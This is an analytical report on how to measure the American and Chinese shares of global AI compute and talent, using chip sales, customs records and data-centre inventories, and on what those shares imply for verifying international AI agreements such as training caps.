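# The American share of the world's AI compute and talent, and what it means for international AI governance

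## What is counted, and what an international agreement would need

The United States has more AI computing power than any other country, and more of the people who know how to use it. Since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, which ranks second, according to *Geopolitics of AI*, a running digest from the research group Epoch AI. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world total at the end of 2025. The 72 per cent figure counts chips by location and the 71 per cent figure counts them by owner, including chips the five companies keep abroad, so the similarity between the two is a coincidence.

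This imbalance affects whether governments can reach any substantial agreement on AI, but it isn't obvious whether it helps or hinders them. A country far ahead may see little reason to accept limits, but it may also be the only one able to make others accept them. Saying more requires clarifying what a "share" of computing power or talent means and what kind of agreement is being considered.

### Compute and its unit

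Compute is the computing power that developers use to build and run AI models. They build a model by training it, which means using a large body of data to adjust the model's internal numbers, often hundreds of billions of them. Running the finished model is called inference. Training and inference both consist mostly of multiplication and addition, and an AI chip is a processor that does a great many of these operations at once. Nvidia's GPUs are the best known. Others include Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and the Ascend series from China's Huawei.

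These chips differ so much in speed that a plain count of them means little. Analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, after the Nvidia chip that AI companies used most in 2023 and 2024:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (the chip's peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ the H100's)

"8-bit" means that the chip uses eight binary digits for each number. Using fewer digits makes calculations faster but less precise. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of estimated shipments, compares chips by their 8-bit speed because the major AI companies now commonly train and run models at that precision. Google's TPUv7 performs 8-bit operations about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

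The unit's weakness is that it uses the speed in the manufacturer's specifications, which a chip reaches only if data arrives fast enough. A language model writes its answer one fragment of a word at a time, and for each fragment the chip has to fetch much of the model from memory. If the memory is slow, the arithmetic units sit idle. Nvidia's H100 and its successor, the H200, contain the same processor, according to the American think tank IFP, so each counts as one H100-equivalent. But the H200 has 141 gigabytes of fast memory against the H100's 80, and it runs models better. Performance also depends on software. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* warns customers not to expect a model trained on one chip to perform well on another without rework.

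Suppose a chip has half the rated speed of an H100, and poor memory and immature software let developers use only half as large a share of that speed as they can on an H100. A million of these chips would count as 500,000 H100-equivalents but do the work of 250,000. A national total that includes many such chips overstates the country's usable compute. Rated speed can also understate growth in capacity. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) proposed an index that adds memory and the links between chips to rated speed. On that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while rated compute grew 2.6-fold (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*).

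Every figure also depends on whether it measures the installed base, meaning all the AI chips in place at a given date, or one year's production. The compute that chipmakers add each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). If that pace holds, the latest twelve months of shipments make up about 60 per cent of the installed base. A country that lost its supply of new chips would therefore lose most of its share within about two years, however many chips it already had.

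### From blueprint to user

Design is the first step in making an AI chip, and nearly all the large designers are American. The main exception is Huawei, which accounted for roughly 6 per cent of the AI chips sold in 2025. IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* describes design as work that takes a year or longer and occupies firms with tens of thousands of employees.

Most chip designers own no factories. They send their designs to TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes almost all leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan, though a plant in Arizona has begun to operate. TSMC packages each processor with high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of very fast memory made by SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that this memory had grown to about two-thirds of the component cost of leading American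 AI chips by the end of 2025. It was then the tightest bottleneck in production. TSMC and the memory makers depend on manufacturing equipment from abroad, above all extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on silicon and are made only by ASML in the Netherlands.

The finished chips go into servers in data centres, where each chip draws around 1,000 watts. Many of the firms that train the best-known models own almost none of the chips, servers or data centres they use. OpenAI rents most of its compute from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic rents from Amazon and Google. Cloud companies like these can also rent compute to developers in other countries, since a customer needs only a network connection.

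The United States dominates the two ends of the chain and depends on foreigners for the middle, though it still controls a good deal of that middle. Under the foreign direct product rule, goods that a foreign factory makes with American technology, software or equipment can need an American export licence, even if they never enter the United States. Korean memory is the clearest case. Samsung shipped an estimated seven million stacks of high-bandwidth memory to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone. New American controls then almost entirely closed the Chinese market to a product made mostly in Korea. The United States relies more on persuasion for lithography, because the Netherlands and other allies run their own export controls. This power lets the United States deny chips to others but does not enable it to make them itself, and a stoppage in Taiwan would cut off American buyers too.

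The United States first controlled AI chips as a class in October 2022; earlier rules had covered chipmaking equipment and particular companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, sets performance thresholds, and exporting a chip above them to China requires a licence, which BIS can refuse. Nvidia responded by making weaker chips for China. According to Epoch AI's chronology, it sold the A800 and H800 there until BIS banned them in October 2023, and then the H20, a much reduced version of the H100, from February 2024 until BIS stopped that as well in April 2025. The government partly loosened the rules later that year. In January 2025 the Biden administration had issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a plan to license chip exports worldwide in tiers, but the Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce it. BIS formally withdrew most of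 it in November 2026, in a rule that also extended the controls to chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), sees a long-run trend towards tighter control "albeit in fits and starts".

### Five meanings of a country's share

If a company in Singapore buys a server full of Nvidia chips, installs it in a data centre in Malaysia and rents it to an AI developer in China, whose compute is it?

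| A country's share can mean | The server counts for |
|---|---|
| Chips its firms design | The United States |
| Chips on its soil | Malaysia |
| Chips its firms own | Singapore |
| Chips its developers use | China |
| Chips its law can reach | The United States, and also Malaysia and Singapore |

Each of these answers is correct, and published figures use different ones. A table of sales by chip designer counts the server under Nvidia. Customs records, if they are accurate, place it in Malaysia. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* credits rented compute to the cloud company that owns it, so the Chinese developer's use of the server would not appear there. A separate Epoch AI dataset, described in *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), estimates the compute that leading developers use. If a Japanese firm took over the Chinese developer's lease, only the fourth row would change, and customs records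 would not show it because no chips would have moved.

Leaving aside joint ventures and shared machines, each chip has one designer's country, one location, one owner and one user at a time, so national shares on each of these measures add up to 100 per cent. Shares measured by legal reach can add up to far more, because several governments can have authority over the same chip. A government with authority over a chip may not exercise that authority. In April 2026 American rules still generally permitted Chinese customers to rent chips abroad, subject to restrictions on end use and to sanctions lists, as Epoch AI noted. By November the legal position of the servers had changed, though they had not moved, and BIS (2026) was describing such rentals as a way around the existing restrictions.

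This kind of reach also has limits that physical possession doesn't. The US government can prosecute the Singaporean company or refuse to license the next shipment to it, but it can't send inspectors into a Malaysian building unless Malaysia agrees.

The "compute gap", the ratio of American to Chinese compute, also depends on how compute is counted. The gap is about seven to one by location, using the percentages above. It would be narrower by use if Chinese developers rent a good deal of compute abroad and American developers do not rent proportionally more.

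### Talent

Counts of researchers also need to separate stock from flow. A country's stock of talent is the number of AI researchers working there at a given date, and the flow is the number who arrive or leave over a period. The United States has more AI talent than any other country, but the number of AI researchers and developers moving there has fallen 89 per cent since 2017, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The fall in the last year alone was 80 per cent. These figures imply that for every 100 people who moved there in 2017, about 55 did so in the year before the latest count and 11 in the latest.

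A country can have a large stock of AI researchers long after arrivals from abroad begin to fall, because the stock includes people who arrived over earlier decades and people who grew up there. Whether it shrinks also depends on departures, retirements and new graduates. Epoch AI found that developers use a leading chip for frontier models (the most capable of their time) for a median of about four years after its release, whereas a researcher's career may last forty. A change in chip supply affects national totals almost at once, much sooner than a change in migration does.

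Researchers, like servers, are hard to assign to a single country. Someone born in China who earned a doctorate in California and works in London counts toward a different country depending on whether the count is by origin, training or employment. Governments also have no equivalent of the foreign direct product rule for what a researcher knows. They can refuse visas and restrict some kinds of work, but they cannot take back the knowledge of someone who has gone home.

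### What governments might agree to

"International AI governance" covers arrangements that have little in common besides the subject. In the least demanding, government institutes could test the same model and compare results, or states could promise to tell one another when an AI system causes serious harm, much as they already do for nuclear accidents. Common security standards for AI companies would demand somewhat more, as would promises about use, such as keeping the decision to launch nuclear weapons in human hands. The most demanding arrangements would limit the training of new models and give each party a way to verify that the others comply. Pacing is also among the more demanding arrangements. Governments or companies would deliberately keep frontier research below its maximum speed while continuing to deploy AI.

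A training limit requires a lot of knowledge about who has which chips, while the light arrangements require almost none. If the cap were 10²⁶ operations per training run, a developer with 10,000 H100s would reach it in just under five months, assuming the chips achieve 40 per cent of their rated 8-bit speed of about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second each. Stanford HAI puts the world's AI compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, so inspectors would be looking for a cluster with roughly one part in 1,700 of the total. A developer willing to wait longer could use a smaller one. Several governments already attach legal duties to models above some compute threshold, but only within their own jurisdictions, where they can demand a company's records. A treaty would require them to trust, or find a way to check, what developers do in other jurisdictions.

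The feasibility of any such agreement depends on whether the main states would want it, could check compliance with it, and could hold outsiders to it.

What a state wants from an agreement depends on what it expects to happen without one, and the most relevant share here is probably the compute its developers can use. A government that expects to win a race has a reason to continue it, but it might also judge that it can safely slow down, which a government with a rival close behind cannot do. The state in second place also has mixed motives, because a cap would stop the leader from pulling away but would make second place permanent if it preserved existing shares.

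Checking depends much more on location and ownership. Inspectors need the consent of the country where the data centre is. Owners hold the purchase records and electricity bills, and a cloud company knows at least the name on the contract. For the server in Malaysia, the evidence is spread across several countries, some of which might not have signed an agreement.

Outsiders include states that refuse to join and companies that move to those states to escape the rules. The American shares that matter in dealing with them are chip design and legal reach. The United States, acting with Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, could deny an outsider most of the world's new AI chips. But denying chips gives outsiders a reason to develop other sources, and the restrictions become less effective as they do. Huawei now builds its Ascend chips through a separate manufacturing chain because American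 controls restricted its access to TSMC. How much outsiders matter depends on the agreement. A pact to report incidents remains useful with half the world outside it, but a cap on training may fail if a single outsider can assemble 10,000 H100s and is willing to use them.

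## Estimates from chip sales, company accounts and customs records

Most chipmakers do not disclose how many AI chips they sell or who ends up with them. Epoch AI therefore estimates sales from company accounts and divides the chips among owners. Since October 2026 it has also used customs records to work out which countries the chips went to. The United States has an enormous lead by both methods, but China's share is about 5 per cent by the first and about 10 per cent by the second.

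### From revenue to chips

The estimates are most reliable for Nvidia, which reports its revenue from data-centre computing every quarter. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) first subtracts between 1 and 5 per cent for software and cloud services, then divides the rest among Nvidia's chip models, relying mostly on the company's earnings commentary. Nvidia said, for example, that Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, brought in $11 billion in the quarter to January 2025. The paper then divides each model's revenue by its average price to estimate the number of chips sold, and uses the chip's rated speed to convert that number into H100-equivalents.

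One entry in their database covers the A100, the H100's predecessor, in the first quarter of 2022 (really the last two months of it, because Nvidia's fiscal quarter began on 31 January):

$1.77 billion ÷ $12,000 per chip ≈ 147,500 chips

147,500 chips × 0.315 ≈ 46,500 H100-equivalents

The 0.315 is the A100's rated 8-bit speed, about 624 trillion operations per second, divided by the H100's 1,979 trillion. The price is a guess, as estimates in press and analyst reports ranged from $10,000 to $15,000. That range is much of the reason the 90 per cent interval is so wide, from 113,000 to 191,000 chips.

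The method can be checked against sales figures that Nvidia later disclosed. In late 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had sold 4 million H100s and H200s and 3 million Blackwells outside China through October. The estimates by You and colleagues were 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The close match for H100s and H200s is weaker evidence than it looks, because they had raised their assumed prices partly to bring the model closer to Huang's figure. The Blackwell estimate, which was 15 per cent too low, is the better test.

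Estimates for the other chipmakers involve more guesswork. Google buys its TPUs through the American chip company Broadcom, which had about $20 billion of AI chip revenue in 2025. Broadcom's management said that custom chips made up about 65 per cent of this, and analysts attribute around 90 per cent of the custom chips to Google, so Google spent roughly $12 billion. You et al. then estimate the price of each TPU from the cost of its parts and an assumed profit margin of 50 to 65 per cent. Their estimate for the TPUv7 is $12,000, while outside estimates range from $8,000 to $13,000. In January 2026 they revised the margins and assumed a faster switch to newer TPU models, which raised their count of TPUs by 5 per cent and their estimate of the compute those TPUs supplied by 36 per cent.

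Amazon's total is based on two data centres with about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips in total, and a judgement that these hold around half of all Trainium2s. For Huawei, You and colleagues choose among other people's estimates. The US Commerce Department put Huawei's 2025 output at 200,000 chips, though it may have meant only those made entirely in China, while the research firm SemiAnalysis put it at about 800,000. They use SemiAnalysis's figure, because its work is more detailed, and get 530,000 H100-equivalents. If 200,000 were the correct total, that estimate would fall by more than half.

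### From chips to owners

Some chips are easy to assign to a country. Google presumably owned all the TPUs delivered through 2025, and Amazon owns its Trainiums. Huawei's chips went overwhelmingly to Chinese customers, as did the weakened chips that Nvidia and its American competitor AMD designed to comply with export controls.

Ownership of Nvidia's mainstream chips is harder to estimate. The company often discloses what share of its data-centre revenue comes from large cloud providers, but doesn't give a full breakdown by name. Epoch AI takes these providers to be Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, and divides the chips among them using capital spending, analysts' reports and evidence from individual data centres. The split is especially uncertain for most of these companies before 2024 and for Oracle before 2025.

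Ownership of AI compute is very concentrated. The five American hyperscalers held 71 per cent of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, Epoch AI found. Google alone held about a quarter, or 5 million H100-equivalents, almost 4 million of them from TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). All Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent, less than any one of the leading American hyperscalers, and their share had been falling.

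Counting only five American companies, the compute gap by ownership is about 14 to one. The true ratio is somewhat higher because other American firms, such as the cloud company CoreWeave and the AI developer xAI, now part of SpaceX, own some of the remaining quarter or so of world compute. Everyone else owns the rest.

These are shares of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Fewer were running, because buyers need weeks or months to install the chips they receive. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) calculates that about 16 million were in operation if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two.

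The world total tripled during 2025. Chipmakers' quarterly additions have doubled about every nine months since 2024 (2.5-fold a year). In 2023 they rose about sixfold, in a surge led by Nvidia's H100 after the release of ChatGPT, according to Epoch AI. Emberson estimated earlier, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, that total capacity had been growing 3.3-fold a year since 2022, a period that includes the 2023 surge. In the third quarter of 2026 Broadcom alone shipped about 800,000 TPUs with the computing power of 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That is a tenth of all the AI computing power the world had bought by the end of 2025. If rated compute grows 2.6-fold over 2026, as it did over the latest twelve months measured, the world total will pass the equivalent of 50 million H100s by the end of the year.

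### Following chips through customs

Company accounts show who paid for a chip but usually not where it went. Customs records can help because TSMC packages nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so almost every chip used elsewhere crosses a border. In principle, a country's new compute is what it imports plus what it makes, minus what it exports. Epoch AI combines customs data from around the world with estimates of domestic production, which matter mainly for China.

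Customs officials classify goods under broad product codes. World Trade Atlas, a trade statistics website, cautions that the codes covering AI chips also cover other chips, computers and parts. Its figures by source country also count goods that only pass through a transit hub as coming from that hub. Analysts therefore have to infer which shipments contain AI chips, which models they are and whether they stayed in the importing country.

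Customs records can reveal discrepancies because two governments record the same shipment. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China registered $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia registered only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Nvidia's accounts could not have revealed this discrepancy, because its revenue would be the same whether or not the servers stayed in Malaysia.

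The customs method puts the American share of compute acquired since 2022 at 72 per cent and the Chinese share at about 10 per cent. The American share of new compute rose to 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report on the data, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). If the cumulative figure runs to the middle of 2026, the American share before that year must have been lower, about 68 per cent based on recent growth rates. The American lead is therefore growing by location as well as by ownership.

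何 also reports that China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number. Since China has 10 per cent of the compute, its average AI chip has about half the rated speed of the average chip elsewhere. China depends more on slower chips, partly because export controls keep the fastest ones out.

The United States and China received all but 18 per cent of the world's compute, leaving that share for every other country, including those of Europe, the Gulf and South-East Asia, as well as Japan and India. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, 18 per cent is 3.6 million, fewer than Google owned. American companies also own some of the compute in these countries. The five hyperscalers and xAI owned about 74 per cent of world compute at the end of 2025, a few percentage points more than the United States seems to have contained. Both estimates have sizeable errors, so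 this difference is weak evidence by itself, but it is consistent with the hyperscalers' common practice of building data centres abroad. A government in Europe or the Gulf may therefore host a good deal of compute that it could inspect but that an American company controls.

### Who uses the compute

Neither method identifies the developers who run their models on the chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates how much compute five American developers use. OpenAI's is the easiest to estimate because the company disclosed the electrical capacity of its data centres, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Dividing that capacity by the power that each generation of chips and servers needs gives the compute. OpenAI's capacity roughly tripled each year while its compute quadrupled, because newer chips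 do more computation per watt.

| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (H100-equivalents, median) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The ranking of companies by the AI compute they use is very different from the ranking by the chips they own. OpenAI, probably the largest user, owns almost none of its chips, while Google owns about 5 million H100-equivalents and lets its frontier developer use perhaps a third of them. About half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which rents chips to outside customers and runs Google's models for companies. Google uses other chips to select advertisements and search results.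 Epoch AI cites outside estimates that Meta's recommendation systems, which choose what appears in an Instagram feed, used about half of the company's AI compute in mid-2025.

OpenAI's figure also depends on whether it includes the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own cloud customers. Microsoft shares the revenue with OpenAI, but OpenAI does not control those chips. Including them would raise the figure by around 25 per cent.

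The five medians add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38 per cent of the world's operating compute if installation takes one quarter. So the best-equipped frontier developers had less than half of the world's AI compute. The rest ran smaller companies' language models, image and video generators, robotics and biology models, and recommendation systems. This matters for an agreement that limits training, because owners can move chips from one use to another. Meta turned sharply towards frontier AI in late 2025, and in 2026 xAI agreed to rent a whole data centre of about 300,000 H100-equivalents to its competitor Anthropic. Inspectors who monitored only the compute that frontier developers used at the start of an agreement would miss more than half of the compute that could later be used for frontier AI.

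That spare capacity may not last. OpenAI and Anthropic used 15 to 20 per cent of operating compute at the end of 2025, and their compute was growing faster than the world's. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, if they began with 20 per cent and quadrupled their compute every year while the world total tripled, they would have 40 per cent after two and a half years and about 80 per cent after five. More recent spending figures are broadly in line with this. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, and Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026.

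All five developers are American, so these estimates do not show China's share of use. But just over 5 per cent of 20 million H100-equivalents is about a million, so OpenAI alone was probably using more compute at the end of 2025 than all Chinese companies were known to own.

### Why China has 5 per cent or 10 per cent

The biggest difference between the two Chinese figures is that the ownership estimate leaves out smuggled chips, hence the word "known" in that comparison. These chips are in the world total, but they are counted under whichever customer first bought them from Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Counting the median amount as Chinese raises China's share from just over 5 per cent to between 8 and 9 per cent. The low estimate would raise it to less than 7 per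 cent and the high one to about 13 per cent, so smuggling could explain anywhere from less than half of the difference to all of it.

Customs records include smuggled chips only if someone declares them on arrival in China, as apparently happened with the Malaysian servers.

The two figures also cover different dates and different chips. The ownership estimate stops at the end of 2025, when official Nvidia exports to China were paused and the company was preparing to resume them in 2026 with the H200. Huawei is the only Chinese chipmaker it counts. The customs-based figure includes the chips China makes for itself, which may include those of smaller Chinese designers. A company's chips are not always in its home country, but this probably matters less, because Epoch AI thinks most chips owned by Chinese companies are in China.

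The 10 per cent figure is the better guide to how much compute China has within its borders, though it could still be too low. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up there, not far below OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025. Even an accurate count of chips in China would understate what Chinese developers can use, because they also rent chips abroad, which neither method includes. American negotiators who relied on the ownership figures would believe their country had at least a 14-to-one lead, while Chinese negotiators with better knowledge of their own side might put it at seven to one or less.

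### Idle, hidden and military chips

Chips that have been sold may not be in use. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, November 2026) cited a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, waiting for permission to enter mainland China, where the government had not approved large-scale imports. In H100-equivalents, this stockpile was more than half as large as everything Chinese companies were known to own a year earlier. Whether it belongs in China's total depends on whether the total is meant to measure possession or use. Epoch AI's sales data also include chips that have since broken or gone out of service, though this makes little difference while the total grows so quickly.

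The accounts also don't measure how well anyone uses the chips. By rated speed, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the largest source of AI compute in China, but Epoch AI cautions that this may not reflect real performance.

Military and other government use is almost impossible to identify in these data. The sales data identify chip models and the ownership data identify companies, but a hyperscaler's chips are counted as its own even if it rents them to a defence ministry. Epoch AI groups all chips sold to companies based in China into a single category, which does not mean that the Chinese government owns them. If a ministry bought servers through an intermediary, they could be listed under another name or under "other" owners.

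How well a government can hide its chips depends on where they come from. A government without chip factories can hide who has a chip but can hardly hide that the chip exists, because TSMC made it and a designer recorded the revenue. The world total would still include its secret stock, but attributed to the wrong owner. China can make some chips outside that system, and estimates of Huawei's 2025 output differ by a factor of four, so the total could entirely miss chips from a hidden production line there.

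Even for chips made in Taiwan, the accounts are too imprecise to reveal a hidden cluster. The estimate of Blackwell sales was about 460,000 chips below Nvidia's own number. An error of that size would hide a cluster of 10,000 H100s, which could reach a cap of 10²⁶ operations in five months.

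## Inventories of data centres and national statistics

Chip accounts and customs records give totals for companies and countries. To make an inventory, researchers find data centres one at a time, estimate the compute in each and add up the results. This shows how concentrated a country's compute is, which sales figures can't. But an inventory contains only the sites that have been found, so national shares calculated from it can be badly wrong if researchers found a larger fraction of the sites in one country than in another.

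### From cooling units to chips

Epoch AI's public inventory contained 99 sites in late November 2026. According to its *Methodology*, researchers get leads from news, company announcements and older databases, then look for the sites in satellite images. A modern AI data centre has large cooling units on or around the building, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, a combination that warehouses and factories lack. In the United States, diesel generators normally require an air quality permit, and the application gives their number and size. Some companies also disclose how many chips they have installed.

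If nobody has published the number of chips in a data centre, the researchers estimate it from the building's cooling equipment. Computers turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so the cooling equipment limits how many chips the building can run.

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Number of chips = IT power ÷ power per chip, including its share of the server and network

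IT power is the electricity available to the computing equipment, and the overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. The researchers estimated the capacity of each cooling unit with a statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated 210.5 megawatts of cooling. The water flow listed in a permit for the towers gives a similar figure of about 212 megawatts.

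Most estimates are less exact. Where the researchers had another figure for comparison, the model's result was between 77 and 118 per cent of it, but they had tuned the model on those same figures, so it may do worse on new sites. They think their estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 per cent of the time. Mistaking one kind of cooling unit for another can produce much larger errors. The researchers once mistook condensers for cooling towers at a Microsoft building in Wisconsin and estimated its power at 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of its size. Amazon's standard buildings can house tens of thousands of chips with no obvious cooling units outside.

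*US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that the inventory covered about 27 per cent of the world's AI compute in July 2026. By 3 December, Epoch AI put the inventory's coverage at 46 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval from 30 to 79 per cent. The missing compute is probably in many sites below 100 megawatts, which attract less attention. Most of the listed sites are American, partly because American permits are often online. Liang counted three Chinese sites among the largest 60, but the number may be low partly because Chinese sites are hard to find.

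### The 2025 inventory and what came after it

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) had earlier tried to calculate national shares this way in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. They compiled data on 500 AI supercomputers that opened between 2019 and early 2025, each with at least 1 per cent of the performance of the leading system at the time. In March 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the total performance in the dataset and China about 15 per cent.

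Pilz and colleagues' data covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and the coverage was uneven. They found 43 per cent of Meta's compute, 10 per cent of Amazon's, none of Apple's and about 2 per cent of the Nvidia chips made for the Chinese market. In so small a sample, one site can change the results a lot. xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips, accounted for nearly a quarter of the 850,000 H100-equivalents they found in the United States. China's share in the data rose from about 20 per cent in 2019 to 40 per cent in early 2022 before falling again, and they could not tell whether the peak was real.

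The compute gap also depended on the numerical precision used to measure it. At 16-bit precision, the American systems had about five times the performance of the Chinese ones. In H100-equivalents, which credited each chip with its speed at the lowest precision it supported, the ratio for the same sites was nearly eight to one, because the chips at the Chinese sites gained less speed from lower precision.

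Pilz and colleagues' estimate of the American share is close to the 72 per cent in the customs data, but their estimate of the Chinese share looks too high compared with the customs figure of 10 per cent. The largest sites have also grown faster than their 2025 paper projected. It extrapolated to a leading system of about 500,000 H100-equivalents in June 2026, but Colossus 2, the successor to Colossus, reached 1.1 million that month. Epoch AI found that the record for the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, compared with every nine months in the paper.

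One of the paper's firmer findings is that ownership shifted to companies. Governments and universities had about 60 per cent of the computing performance in 2019 and about 15 per cent in 2025, while companies' share rose from under 40 per cent to about 80 per cent. The true shift was probably larger, because companies are more secretive than public laboratories. If governments agreed to limit AI training, the limits would therefore apply mostly to machines they do not own.

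### Huawei's site at Horinger

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) is the most detailed public study of a Chinese site. Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has three zones. Satellite images show nearly identical three-storey buildings in all three, but few cooling towers in the North zone. AI servers tend to use more than ten times as much power in the same space as the industry average, and therefore need more cooling, so Cottier and Bye concluded that the North zone was unlikely to house powerful AI chips and left it out.

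That left four apparently complete buildings in the other two zones, with enough cooling for 286 megawatts of computing equipment. To find out whether the buildings were running, Cottier and Bye looked for water vapour above the cooling towers and coloured traces around the fans. A moving fan leaves these traces because a satellite camera records different colours at slightly different moments. Three of the buildings showed signs of operation. Cottier and Bye found none at the fourth, which they expected to start by December 2026.

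Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) scales the power estimate by the reported share of server racks in use in the area, about 76 per cent, which gives 216 megawatts for the four buildings and 170 for the three running ones. Cottier and Bye infer the mix of chips from Huawei's estimated sales, assuming that the company installed chips about four months after selling them. They estimate that the site holds about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C has about 0.76 times the rated speed of an H100, according to Huawei's disclosures, so the whole site comes to about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent interval from 36,000 to 141,000.

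The comparison was with Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world by compute. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimated 1,112,000 H100-equivalents and 946 megawatts there, partly from chip numbers that its owner had disclosed to investors. Horinger had 7 per cent as much compute. The difference comes from both the size of the site and the quality of the chips:

946 megawatts ÷ 170 megawatts ≈ 5.6 times the power

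1,175 ÷ 476 H100-equivalents per megawatt ≈ 2.5 times the compute from each unit of power

5.6 × 2.5 ≈ 14 times the compute

China could narrow the first of these gaps by building more, and it has plentiful electricity. Narrowing the second depends on better chips, which export controls make harder for Huawei to produce.

The 7 per cent is a rough figure. The interval for Horinger alone would allow 3 to 13 per cent, and the estimate depends on an assumed chip mix and on Huawei's own account of its chips' speed. As a plausibility check, Cottier and Bye note that the estimate implies Horinger had received 11 per cent of all the 910Cs sold by the end of March 2026. Colossus 2 has also grown. By late November Epoch AI estimated that it had 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, which would reduce the 7 per cent to 5.5 per cent.

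Horinger may not be China's largest site. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates 123,000 H100-equivalents at another campus in Inner Mongolia, possibly used by ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. That is about 8 per cent of the latest figure for Colossus 2. China therefore seems further behind in its largest sites than in total compute, where the United States leads by about seven to one when compute is counted by location. The gap in site size matters less if developers can train one model across several sites, as Google DeepMind and OpenAI reportedly have.

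Horinger has 7 per cent of the leading site's compute, but if its chips achieved 40 per cent of their rated speed, it would reach a training cap of 10²⁶ operations in about 18 days. A gap that matters a lot in a race may therefore matter little for such a cap, because both sites are far larger than the smallest site that inspectors would need to watch.

### Why the number of data centres says little

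Stanford HAI counts 5,427 data centres in the United States in 2025, more than ten times as many as any other country. Germany comes second with 529, followed by the United Kingdom with 523 and China with 449. The figures come from Cloudscene, a commercial directory, and include data centres of every kind, so a building that stores company e-mail counts as much as Colossus 2. Stanford HAI warns that the counts do not reflect size, computing capacity or how much of each facility is in use.

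Directories differ even on the number of buildings. Another directory, Data Center Map, lists just over 3,000 in the United States, according to Newsweek's *China’s AI Data Center Boom* (2026). For China, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi of SemiAnalysis tracked more than 1,000 in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026), over twice Cloudscene's 449. SemiAnalysis sells its inventory to companies, so outsiders can't check most of it. But a provincial figure also suggests that 449 is far too low. Jiangsu province alone had 284 data centres in operation at the end of 2025, according to the Jiangsu Provincial Government's *Jiangsu’s Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026).

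Jiangsu also shows that a count of data centres is a poor measure of computing power. Its 284 data centres had a total of 88 exaFLOPS (one exaFLOPS is a quintillion, or 10¹⁸, calculations per second). Guizhou, in the south-west, had built or was building only 50, but China Daily (2026) reported more than 150 exaFLOPS there. If both provinces measure computing power in the same way, the average site in Guizhou has almost ten times as much as the average site in Jiangsu.

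Electrical power is a better measure than the number of buildings. Everlyn and colleagues put American data centre capacity at 56 gigawatts by the end of 2026 and Chinese capacity at more than 24. The American lead is twelve to one by Cloudscene's count of buildings, 2.3 to one by power, and about seven to one by AI compute. But the power figures include ordinary servers and don't account for how much computing each chip does per watt.

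### China's exaFLOPS

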